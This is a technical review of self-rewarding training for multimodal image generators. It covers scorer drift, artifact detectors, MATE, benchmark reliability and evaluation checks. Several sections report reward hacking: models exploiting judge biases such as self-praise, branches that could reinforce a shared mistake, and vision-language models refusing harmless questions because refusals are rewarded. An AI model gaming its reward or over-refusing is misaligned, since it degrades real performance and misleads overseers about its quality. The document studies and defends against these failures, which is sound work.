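The detector and the prompt checker led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. HPS led to oversaturated colours, and adding the detector only partly helped. All four models drew distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The researchers then tested whether reward models could recognise such distortions, using 202 pairs of images in which one image had them and the other did not. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, HPS was right 53% of the time and the prompt checker 56%, with ties on 149 pairs. The researchers' own detector, ArtifactReward, reached 80%. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, using an instruction that they optimised automatically on about 200 labelled images.

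Adding ArtifactReward during training improved realism on WISE:

| Reward used in training | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Janus-Pro-1B) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Object detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |
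| Prompt checker | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| Prompt checker and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 |

The untrained model, in the first row, has the lowest realism in the table, so on this test even the rewards that the model exploited improved its images overall. The evidence that the original rewards did harm comes from other measures, such as a decline in aesthetic scores under the detector and the prompt checker, and from inspecting the images.

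The prompt likelihood probably misses similar defects, since a cat with five legs is still easy to recognise as a cat. Scoring the same 202 pairs would test this with only 404 teacher-forced passes. If the likelihood did little better than chance, a developer could add an artifact detector, which requires some labelled images and a second model during training.

A developer could protect variety by subtracting a penalty from each image's reward based on how similar it is to the rest of the group. A group of 16 images has only 120 pairs to compare, so this takes little compute, but too large a penalty would reward odd images merely for being different.

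### A scorer that changes during training

The published methods differ in whether the scorer can change as the generator trains:

| Method | Weights that compute the reward |
|---|---|
| SUDER, one model | Those of the model in training, with no mention of a frozen copy |
| SUDER, two models | Those of the other model, frozen for one epoch at a time |
| GvU (Pan and colleagues) | Those of the model in training, with no mention of a frozen copy |
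| Self-SpectraReward (Huang and colleagues) | Unclear |
| SRUM (Jin and colleagues) | A frozen understanding module |

Huang and colleagues describe their outside scorers as frozen. For self-scoring, their notation shows the scorer as a branch of the model being trained, but it doesn't specify whether the scores come from the model's current weights or a saved copy.

SUDER provides indirect evidence that a scorer can shift. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro only on descriptions, the generation branch, whose likelihoods guided the training, got worse at drawing. The descriptions still improved on benchmarks, which suggests that the shift didn't ruin its ranking of them. In GvU, the scorer's results on understanding benchmarks hardly changed.

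The danger is that the two branches adopt the same mistake, since a uniform shift in the scores cancels within a group. For example, the generation branch might start to draw llamas for "alpaca" while the understanding branch starts to describe llamas as alpacas. Each change raises the other branch's score, so both rewards rise while the model gets worse at telling the animals apart.

A developer can measure how much the scorer has shifted by saving some images before training and scoring them again later. Suppose the average score of new images rises from −0.70 to −0.50, while the average for the saved images rises from −0.70 to −0.60. Half of the apparent improvement then comes from the change in the scorer.

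Scoring with a frozen copy of the model prevents such shifts. A copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, but some methods can avoid storing an extra one. GRPO with a drift penalty already uses a frozen reference model, which could also compute the rewards. With LoRA, which GvU uses, switching off the added matrices recovers the original weights.

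A frozen copy used as the scorer can't improve, so training can keep exploiting its original mistakes. Refreshing the copy after each epoch is a compromise, and a developer can test each new copy before using it.

### How a model learns to exploit a judge

In ordinary training, it's hard to see when hacking starts, because nobody knows the judge's weaknesses in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a weakness themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a text model, to write answers that a larger model scored against written criteria. A second judge added a 0.5 bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers could then track the original score and the bonus separately.

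They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. On VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, the results were:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Specific format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | Did not begin | Not reported |

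The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high for good answers as for bad ones. The model learned a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together.

Once hacking began, the share of answers using the feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time even when asked directly.

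Reward hacking also made the model perform worse. Training with the unbiased judge raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7.

If the same pattern holds for images, models should exploit features common in good pictures, such as sharp, central objects, before they discover rare tricks such as writing the prompt in the image. A short run without visible hacking is therefore only weak evidence that a longer run would avoid it. Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL for 380 steps, fewer than the text model took to exploit self-praise, although steps aren't directly comparable between such different models.

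### Reward hacking in models that answer questions about images

A larger experiment, from July 2026, concerns models that take images as input but write text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards:

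- An outcome-only reward scored the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals.
- An answer-aware reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer.
- An evidence-aware reward also checked for visual evidence by matching keywords, and penalised invented details.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. Yao and colleagues sorted the failures into three categories. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless questions because refusing is rewarded. In evidence hacking, it mentions things in the image without basing its answer on them. In reward-form hacking, it repeats a high-scoring template whatever the input.

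Their main measure, the reward hacking rate, is the share of outputs that the judge classified as hacking:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, with keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but a better reward reduced hacking at every model size. On ambiguous questions, the smallest model's hacking rate with the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1%.

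Two other measures compare each answer with one from the same model before reinforcement learning. The worse rate is the share of answers that the judge rated lower than before, and the reward–oracle gap is the average change in the judge's rating on a ten-point scale. With the outcome-only reward, even the 32B model gave worse answers 54.9% of the time, and its average rating fell by 0.64. With the answer-aware reward, its average rating rose by 0.22, even though 26.4% of its answers got worse.

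The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacking among outputs that earned more reward than the earlier model's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures, because this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate in several settings. But the rate also counts cases where the earlier output was already a failure. If 25 of 50 higher-reward outputs are hacks and 20 of those were hacks before training, the rate is 50% although training created only five. The "worse rate" is stronger evidence because it shows that answers deteriorated.

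Yao and colleagues also argue that visual evidence helps when a reliable model checks it. Adding keyword-checked evidence to the answer-aware reward increased hacking on the safety questions. On questions about charts, adding evidence checked by a vision-language judge lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the two results differ in task as well as checker. The same model also judged the evidence during training and evaluated the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy its evaluator.

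None of these rewards is a likelihood, and the models don't generate images, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often self-rewarding fails. The closest parallel is a describer that mentions a gull because a correct guess would raise its reward more than a wrong guess would lower it.

### Drift penalties, early stopping and outside signals

A drift penalty is easy to add, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the example with the sign, κ = 0.2 keeps signs rare but leaves 7.5% of images with five cats. A weaker penalty removes nearly all of those images but produces many more signs. Wang, Hao and colleagues describe an objective that includes such a penalty, and their model still learned to exploit the judge. In SUDER, the GRPO version uses a penalty weight of 0.04, while the SimPO version, which produced the main results, has no penalty.

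Training can be stopped before reward hacking becomes common, but the developer needs a measure other than the reward to decide when. With HPS as the reward, Janus-Pro's results began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. By contrast, Pan and colleagues trained the regular version of X-Omni for 12,000 steps, and its reward and its scores on GenEval, DPG-Bench and GenEval++ all kept rising, so stopping at 1,200 steps would have lost most of the gains.

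That run is the best evidence that a likelihood self-reward can withstand long training. However, all three benchmarks mainly measure how well images follow prompts, so a loss of variety or an increase in distorted limbs might not show up in the scores.

Generating images for occasional checks takes little compute. Huang and colleagues generated 512 images per training step, so a check with 200 images requires less than half as much generation as one step. If people judge the images, the judging will cost more than the generation.

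An outside signal can cover specific weaknesses, such as distorted objects or counting, while the self-reward covers the rest. The signal has to be reliable, since training can exploit it too. Yao and colleagues' keyword checks raised the hacking rate at every model size. Adding an outside model also makes self-rewarding less simple, because that model takes memory and may need labelled data.

### Harder inputs with MATE

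Another remedy is to replace inputs that the model already handles well with harder ones. MATE, which Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026) describe in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*, has each branch produce hard inputs for the other. A round that trains the generation branch works as follows:

1. The understanding branch writes four descriptions of an image.
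2. A fixed scorer rejects descriptions that don't match the image well enough. If it rejects all four, the best one stays.
3. The generation branch draws eight images for each remaining description.
4. The fixed scorer rates how well each new image matches its description, and a small bonus rewards similarity to the original image.
5. The description with the lowest average reward becomes the challenge, and the generation branch trains on its eight images.

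Suppose three descriptions of the spaniel and its canoe pass the check, and their images have average scores of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.51. The model trains on the third description, which might mention that the dog is partly behind the canoe.

Other rounds reverse the roles. The generation branch draws four images for a text, and the understanding branch trains on the image it describes worst. The chosen descriptions and images become the inputs for the next epoch, so the inputs change as the model learns.

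MATE uses UnifiedReward, a frozen outside model, as its scorer and SigLIP to measure similarity. It is therefore self-training but not self-rewarding, since the model supplies the challenges and other models grade the answers. Because the scorer is frozen, it can't drift during training, but it still has blind spots. When Hong, Kao and colleagues tested UnifiedReward on their pairs of distorted and undistorted images, it was right only 65% of the time.

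On Janus-Pro-1B, MATE raised GenEval from 74.4 to 76.8, DPG-Bench from 82.1 to 83.8 and the average of nine understanding benchmarks from 56.9 to 57.6. Variants of the method suggest where the gains came from:

| Version | Average of GenEval and DPG-Bench | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.3 | 56.9 |
| Highest-scoring candidate instead of the hardest, inputs from a fixed pool | 79.5 | Between 57.6 and 57.8 |
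| Hardest candidate, inputs from a fixed pool | 79.9 | Between 57.6 and 57.8 |
| MATE | 80.3 | 57.6 |
| MATE without the check in step 2 | 79.3 | 57.3 |

More than half of the generation gain remained without hard or changing inputs, and the understanding gain didn't depend on them. Removing the check did more harm than removing the challenges, probably because the lowest-scoring description is often wrong. Each result comes from one training run, and Zhou, Gan and Wang treat differences of less than a point as suggestive.

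MATE also takes a lot of compute. Each round can require 32 attempts, and the model trains on only eight of them. Training a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter language backbone on 5,000 image–text pairs took about 29 hours on six GPUs.

For comparison, Zhou, Gan and Wang trained Janus-Pro-1B with their own implementation of SUDER. GenEval went from 74.4 to 74.3, and eight of the nine understanding benchmarks fell slightly. Hong and colleagues reported gains for the 7B model, but this isn't a clean replication because the model was smaller and the training data were different. Zhou, Gan and Wang also state that all their training methods shared the same scoring functions, which would mean that their version of SUDER used UnifiedReward instead of likelihoods and so didn't test the self-reward. If it did use likelihoods, the result suggests that the method may not work on smaller models or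 with other data.

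## Checking whether the trained model has improved

A rising self-reward isn't evidence that a model has improved, because training raises whatever number it optimises. Huang and colleagues trained one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on GenEval. It gained 13.0 points on GenEval but only 0.6 on DPG-Bench, while a version trained on prompt likelihood gained 4.6 on DPG-Bench.

Anyone who has to accept or reject a self-rewarded model therefore needs measures that played no part in training. A minimal set of checks is:

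| Stage | Check | Reason to stop or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | How often the scorer ranks a correct image above a wrong one, for each type of error | Accuracy near 50% for an error that matters |
| During training | An outside score, plotted against the self-reward | The outside score falls over several checks while the self-reward rises |
| After training | Blind comparison by people | People don't prefer the new model's images |
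| After training | Variety and image quality | A clear loss in either |
| After training | Understanding tests, and the labelled images again | The understanding branch got worse |
| After training | A control model trained on random pairs | The control improved about as much |

### Ranking labelled images before training

The first check can use the same pairs of correct and incorrect images as the test for shared blind spots. The developer counts how often the correct image gets the higher self-reward.

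The labels need to identify the type of error. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving annotators a checklist of every object, attribute and relation in the prompt and having them tick the ones that the image showed. In a pilot with 200 items, three annotators agreed completely on 91%.

About 100 pairs for each type of error are enough to find serious weaknesses. An accuracy of 80% on 100 pairs has a standard error of 4 points, so it is clearly better than guessing. An accuracy of 58% could easily be chance, and the developer should label more pairs before trusting the scorer with that type of error.

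### How the benchmarks score images

The common benchmarks all use other models to evaluate the images. If an evaluator misses the same errors as the scorer, the benchmark score can rise along with the self-reward even though the errors remain.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is the most widely reported benchmark. It has 553 prompts written from templates such as "a photo of [number] [object]". An object detector looks for the objects in each image. For counting prompts, it has to find exactly the right number. For position, the software compares the centres of the boxes around the objects. For colour, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to classify the colour. An image counts as correct only if it passes every test for its prompt, and the overall score is the average of six task scores.

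The last column below lists errors that each evaluator could plausibly share with a likelihood scorer. Nobody appears to have measured these overlaps.

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Errors it may share with the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Object detector, with CLIP for colours | Distorted but recognisable objects, and most unrequested objects |
| T2I-CompBench | BLIP for attributes, a detector for spatial relations, CLIP for other relations | Mixing up which object has which attribute, or who is doing what |
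| DPG-Bench | mPLUG, an older model that answers questions about images | Missed details in long prompts |
| TIIF-Bench | GPT-4o, or GPT-4.1 in Huang and colleagues' tests | Errors common among large vision-language models, such as miscounting larger groups |
| GenEval 2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | The same, plus any errors typical of Qwen models if the scorer is one |

Some of these measures also barely distinguish between models. On T2I-CompBench's non-spatial relations, Hong and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.311 and the much newer FLUX.1 at 0.313. SUDER's score of 0.314 is therefore weak evidence about whether training helped.

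GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten objects, attributes, counts or relations to get right. The evaluator answers one question about each of these, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. When Kamath and colleagues had people label images as correct or wrong, a randomly chosen correct image scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 94.5% of the time. The score differs from the percentage of correct images, though. BAGEL scored 23.1, but annotators found only 16.0% of its images fully correct.

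Huang and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval 2 score from 18.0 to 30.6 by training it on prompt likelihood, but the scorer they used in training, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also the benchmark's standard evaluator. The generator also improved on TIIF-Bench and DPG-Bench, which use unrelated evaluators, so much of the gain is probably real, though these two results are better evidence of improvement than the GenEval 2 score.

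### GenEval's drift from human judgement

When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched annotators' verdicts for 83% of images, and annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer generators. They collected 23,226 judgements of images from eight models, with three annotators per image. For some images, a language model had first rewritten the prompt in more detail.

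| Model | GenEval, original prompts | People, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL, reasoning first | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The automatic score was about two points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues attribute this drift to changes in the images. The detector learned from COCO photographs, which usually show a dining table from above, with chairs or people around it. When BAGEL drew a table differently, the detector labelled it a bench.

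GenEval's error varies a lot between models, so it may not cancel when a developer compares scores before and after training. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev scores 6.5 points below BAGEL on GenEval, although people rated them almost equally. A self-rewarded model could gain several points just by drawing objects in a way the detector recognises more easily.

There is also little room for improvement, because people already accepted 95.1% of BAGEL's images for rewritten prompts. Huang and colleagues' 5.5-point gain for BAGEL, also on rewritten prompts, is larger than the remaining 4.9 points. Their images were smaller and BAGEL didn't reason first, so people might have accepted fewer of its images before training. Even so, some of the gain probably comes from images that people would already have accepted.

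*EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generation, reports the same problem in an audit of 227 images that GenEval's evaluator had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit didn't include images the evaluator had accepted, so it doesn't show how many wrong images passed. A developer can check for both kinds of error by having people review 100 accepted and 100 rejected images from each version of the model.

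### Familiar and new prompts

A model may improve on prompts like those in its training data without improving in general. Hong and colleagues trained SUDER on T2I-CompBench's training prompts and tested it on the same benchmark, so GenEval is the more independent test.

T2I-CompBench and GenEval both test whether a model matches colours to objects, and Janus-Pro scored 0.64 on each before training. After training, its score was about 14 points higher on T2I-CompBench and 7 points higher on GenEval. Familiarity with T2I-CompBench's prompts may explain part of this difference, although the two scores aren't on the same scale. For spatial relations, the gain was about five points on both benchmarks, so familiarity doesn't seem to inflate every result.

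It's also worth checking that the training and test prompts don't overlap. Hong and colleagues report 5,600 training prompts and a total benchmark size of 6,000, which would leave only 400 for testing. The two numbers may come from different versions of T2I-CompBench.

Benchmarks such as GenEval use templates, so a search for identical prompts can miss overlap between the training and test prompts. The developer can replace all object names, colours and numbers with placeholders and compare what remains, so that "a photo of two dogs" and "a photo of four benches" count as the same prompt. This check would be useful for Pan and colleagues' method, because their training prompts concentrate on skills that GenEval also tests.

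### How large a difference has to be

On GenEval, BAGEL reached 89.5 with its own scorer and 88.3 with Qwen3-VL-30B. To tell whether this gap reflects a real difference, we need to know how much each trained model's score would change with a new set of generated images.

Ghosh and colleagues generate four images per prompt, or 2,212 in total. Huang and colleagues' task scores are also consistent with four images per prompt. For example, their score of 98.4% on the 80 single-object prompts matches 315 correct images out of 320. With one image per prompt, no whole number of correct images out of 80 would give that score.

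With pₖ for the share of correct images on task k and nₖ for the number of images, the standard error of a GenEval score is

SE = (1/6) · √(Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ), summed over the six tasks.

This gives a standard error of 0.63 points for BAGEL's own scorer and 0.66 for the outside scorer. The standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 0.66²), or about 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.2-point gap runs from −0.6 to 3.0, so we can't tell from this result which scorer is better. The 5.5-point improvement over the untrained model is clearer, at more than five standard errors.

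The formula assumes that all images are independent. In practice, the four images for a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.9 to 1.4 points. On the other hand, both models get the same prompts and probably find many of the same ones hard, which makes the difference more stable. A bootstrap takes both effects into account:

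1. Draw 553 prompts at random from the benchmark, with replacement, keeping the number for each task the same.
2. Calculate both models' scores on the images for those prompts.
3. Record the difference.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Using fewer images per prompt increases the standard error. *DraCo* (2025), which also builds on BAGEL, used one image per prompt in its experiments because BAGEL is slow. With scores near 89, using one image per prompt would double the standard error of a difference to about 1.8 points. Under the independence assumption, a developer would need about 18 images per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points.

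These calculations don't include the variation between training runs. The developer has to repeat the training with each scorer to conclude that one scorer, and not just one trained model, is better than another.

### Following an outside score during training

At regular intervals, the developer should save the model, generate images for a fixed set of prompts and record both the self-reward and an outside score. Plotting one against the other makes it easier to find the point after which the self-reward keeps rising but the outside score doesn't.

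A single drop in the outside score is often noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that benchmark scores based on one image per prompt have noise of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt reduces the noise to 0.6 and 1.2 points. With one image per prompt, a two-point drop at one check is a reason to test again before stopping.

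Choosing the saved version with the highest score also biases that score upward. If ten versions are equally good and each GenEval score has an independent standard error of 0.63 points, the highest score will be about one point too high on average. The final test should therefore use prompts that the developer didn't use to choose the version.

### People, variety, quality and understanding

For the human comparison, each annotator sees a prompt and two unlabeled images in random order, one from before training and one from after. It helps to ask separately which image follows the prompt better and which looks better. Kamath and colleagues asked about both alignment and quality so that annotators wouldn't confuse the two. If people truly prefer the new model 55% of the time, a test with about 800 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

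To measure variety, the developer can generate 16 images for each prompt with both the old and new models and compare how similar the images are, using an image encoder that wasn't used in training. A loss of variety isn't always bad. If the prompt asks for two cats, and the old model drew one to five while the new one always draws two, the new model's images should be more alike. Comparing only the correct images avoids penalizing the new model for this. *EvalGIM* (2024) describes a software library that measures variety, realism and consistency with the prompt together, which makes it easier to see when one improves at the expense of another.

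The developer can check image quality by having people mark malformed objects in a few hundred images from each version of the model, or by using an artifact detector whose accuracy is known.

The understanding branch needs testing even if the developer only cares about images, because it will score any further round. Besides running the usual benchmarks, the developer should have the branch rescore the labelled pairs it scored before training. If it now ranks fewer of them correctly, it shouldn't score another round. When training also covers descriptions, people should count the invented objects in descriptions from the model before and after training, and the developer should compare the descriptions' lengths.

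### A control with random pairs

Some of a model's improvement may come from further training on its own images, regardless of their scores. To measure this part, the developer trains a second copy of the original model as a control. The training is the same, except that the developer picks two candidates from each group at random and randomly labels one as better. With GRPO, the developer instead shuffles the rewards within each group.

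The reported gain should be the trained model's improvement over this control. With SRUM, for example, unweighted training on BAGEL's own images produced about half of the gain on T2I-ReasonBench, so only the other half should be credited to the scores.

Qu and colleagues ran a similar control for SILMM, which scores images by answers to questions, but the main experiments with likelihood self-rewards have none:

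| Check | Hong and colleagues (SUDER) | Pan and colleagues (GvU) | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on labelled images | No | No | Examples only |
| Outside scores during training | T2I-CompBench and LLaVA-Bench | GenEval, DPG-Bench and GenEval++ | Sample images only |
| Blind human comparison | No | No | No |
| Variety | No | No | No |
| Separate test of image quality | No | No | No |
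| Understanding tests after training | Six benchmarks | Seven benchmarks | No |
| Random-pair control | No | No | No |

The missing control matters least for Huang and colleagues. Using ratings as the reward made BAGEL worse, so further training on its own images doesn't automatically improve it. SUDER and GvU have no comparable run with a different reward. A random-pair control would take about as much compute as the original training and would need no human labels.
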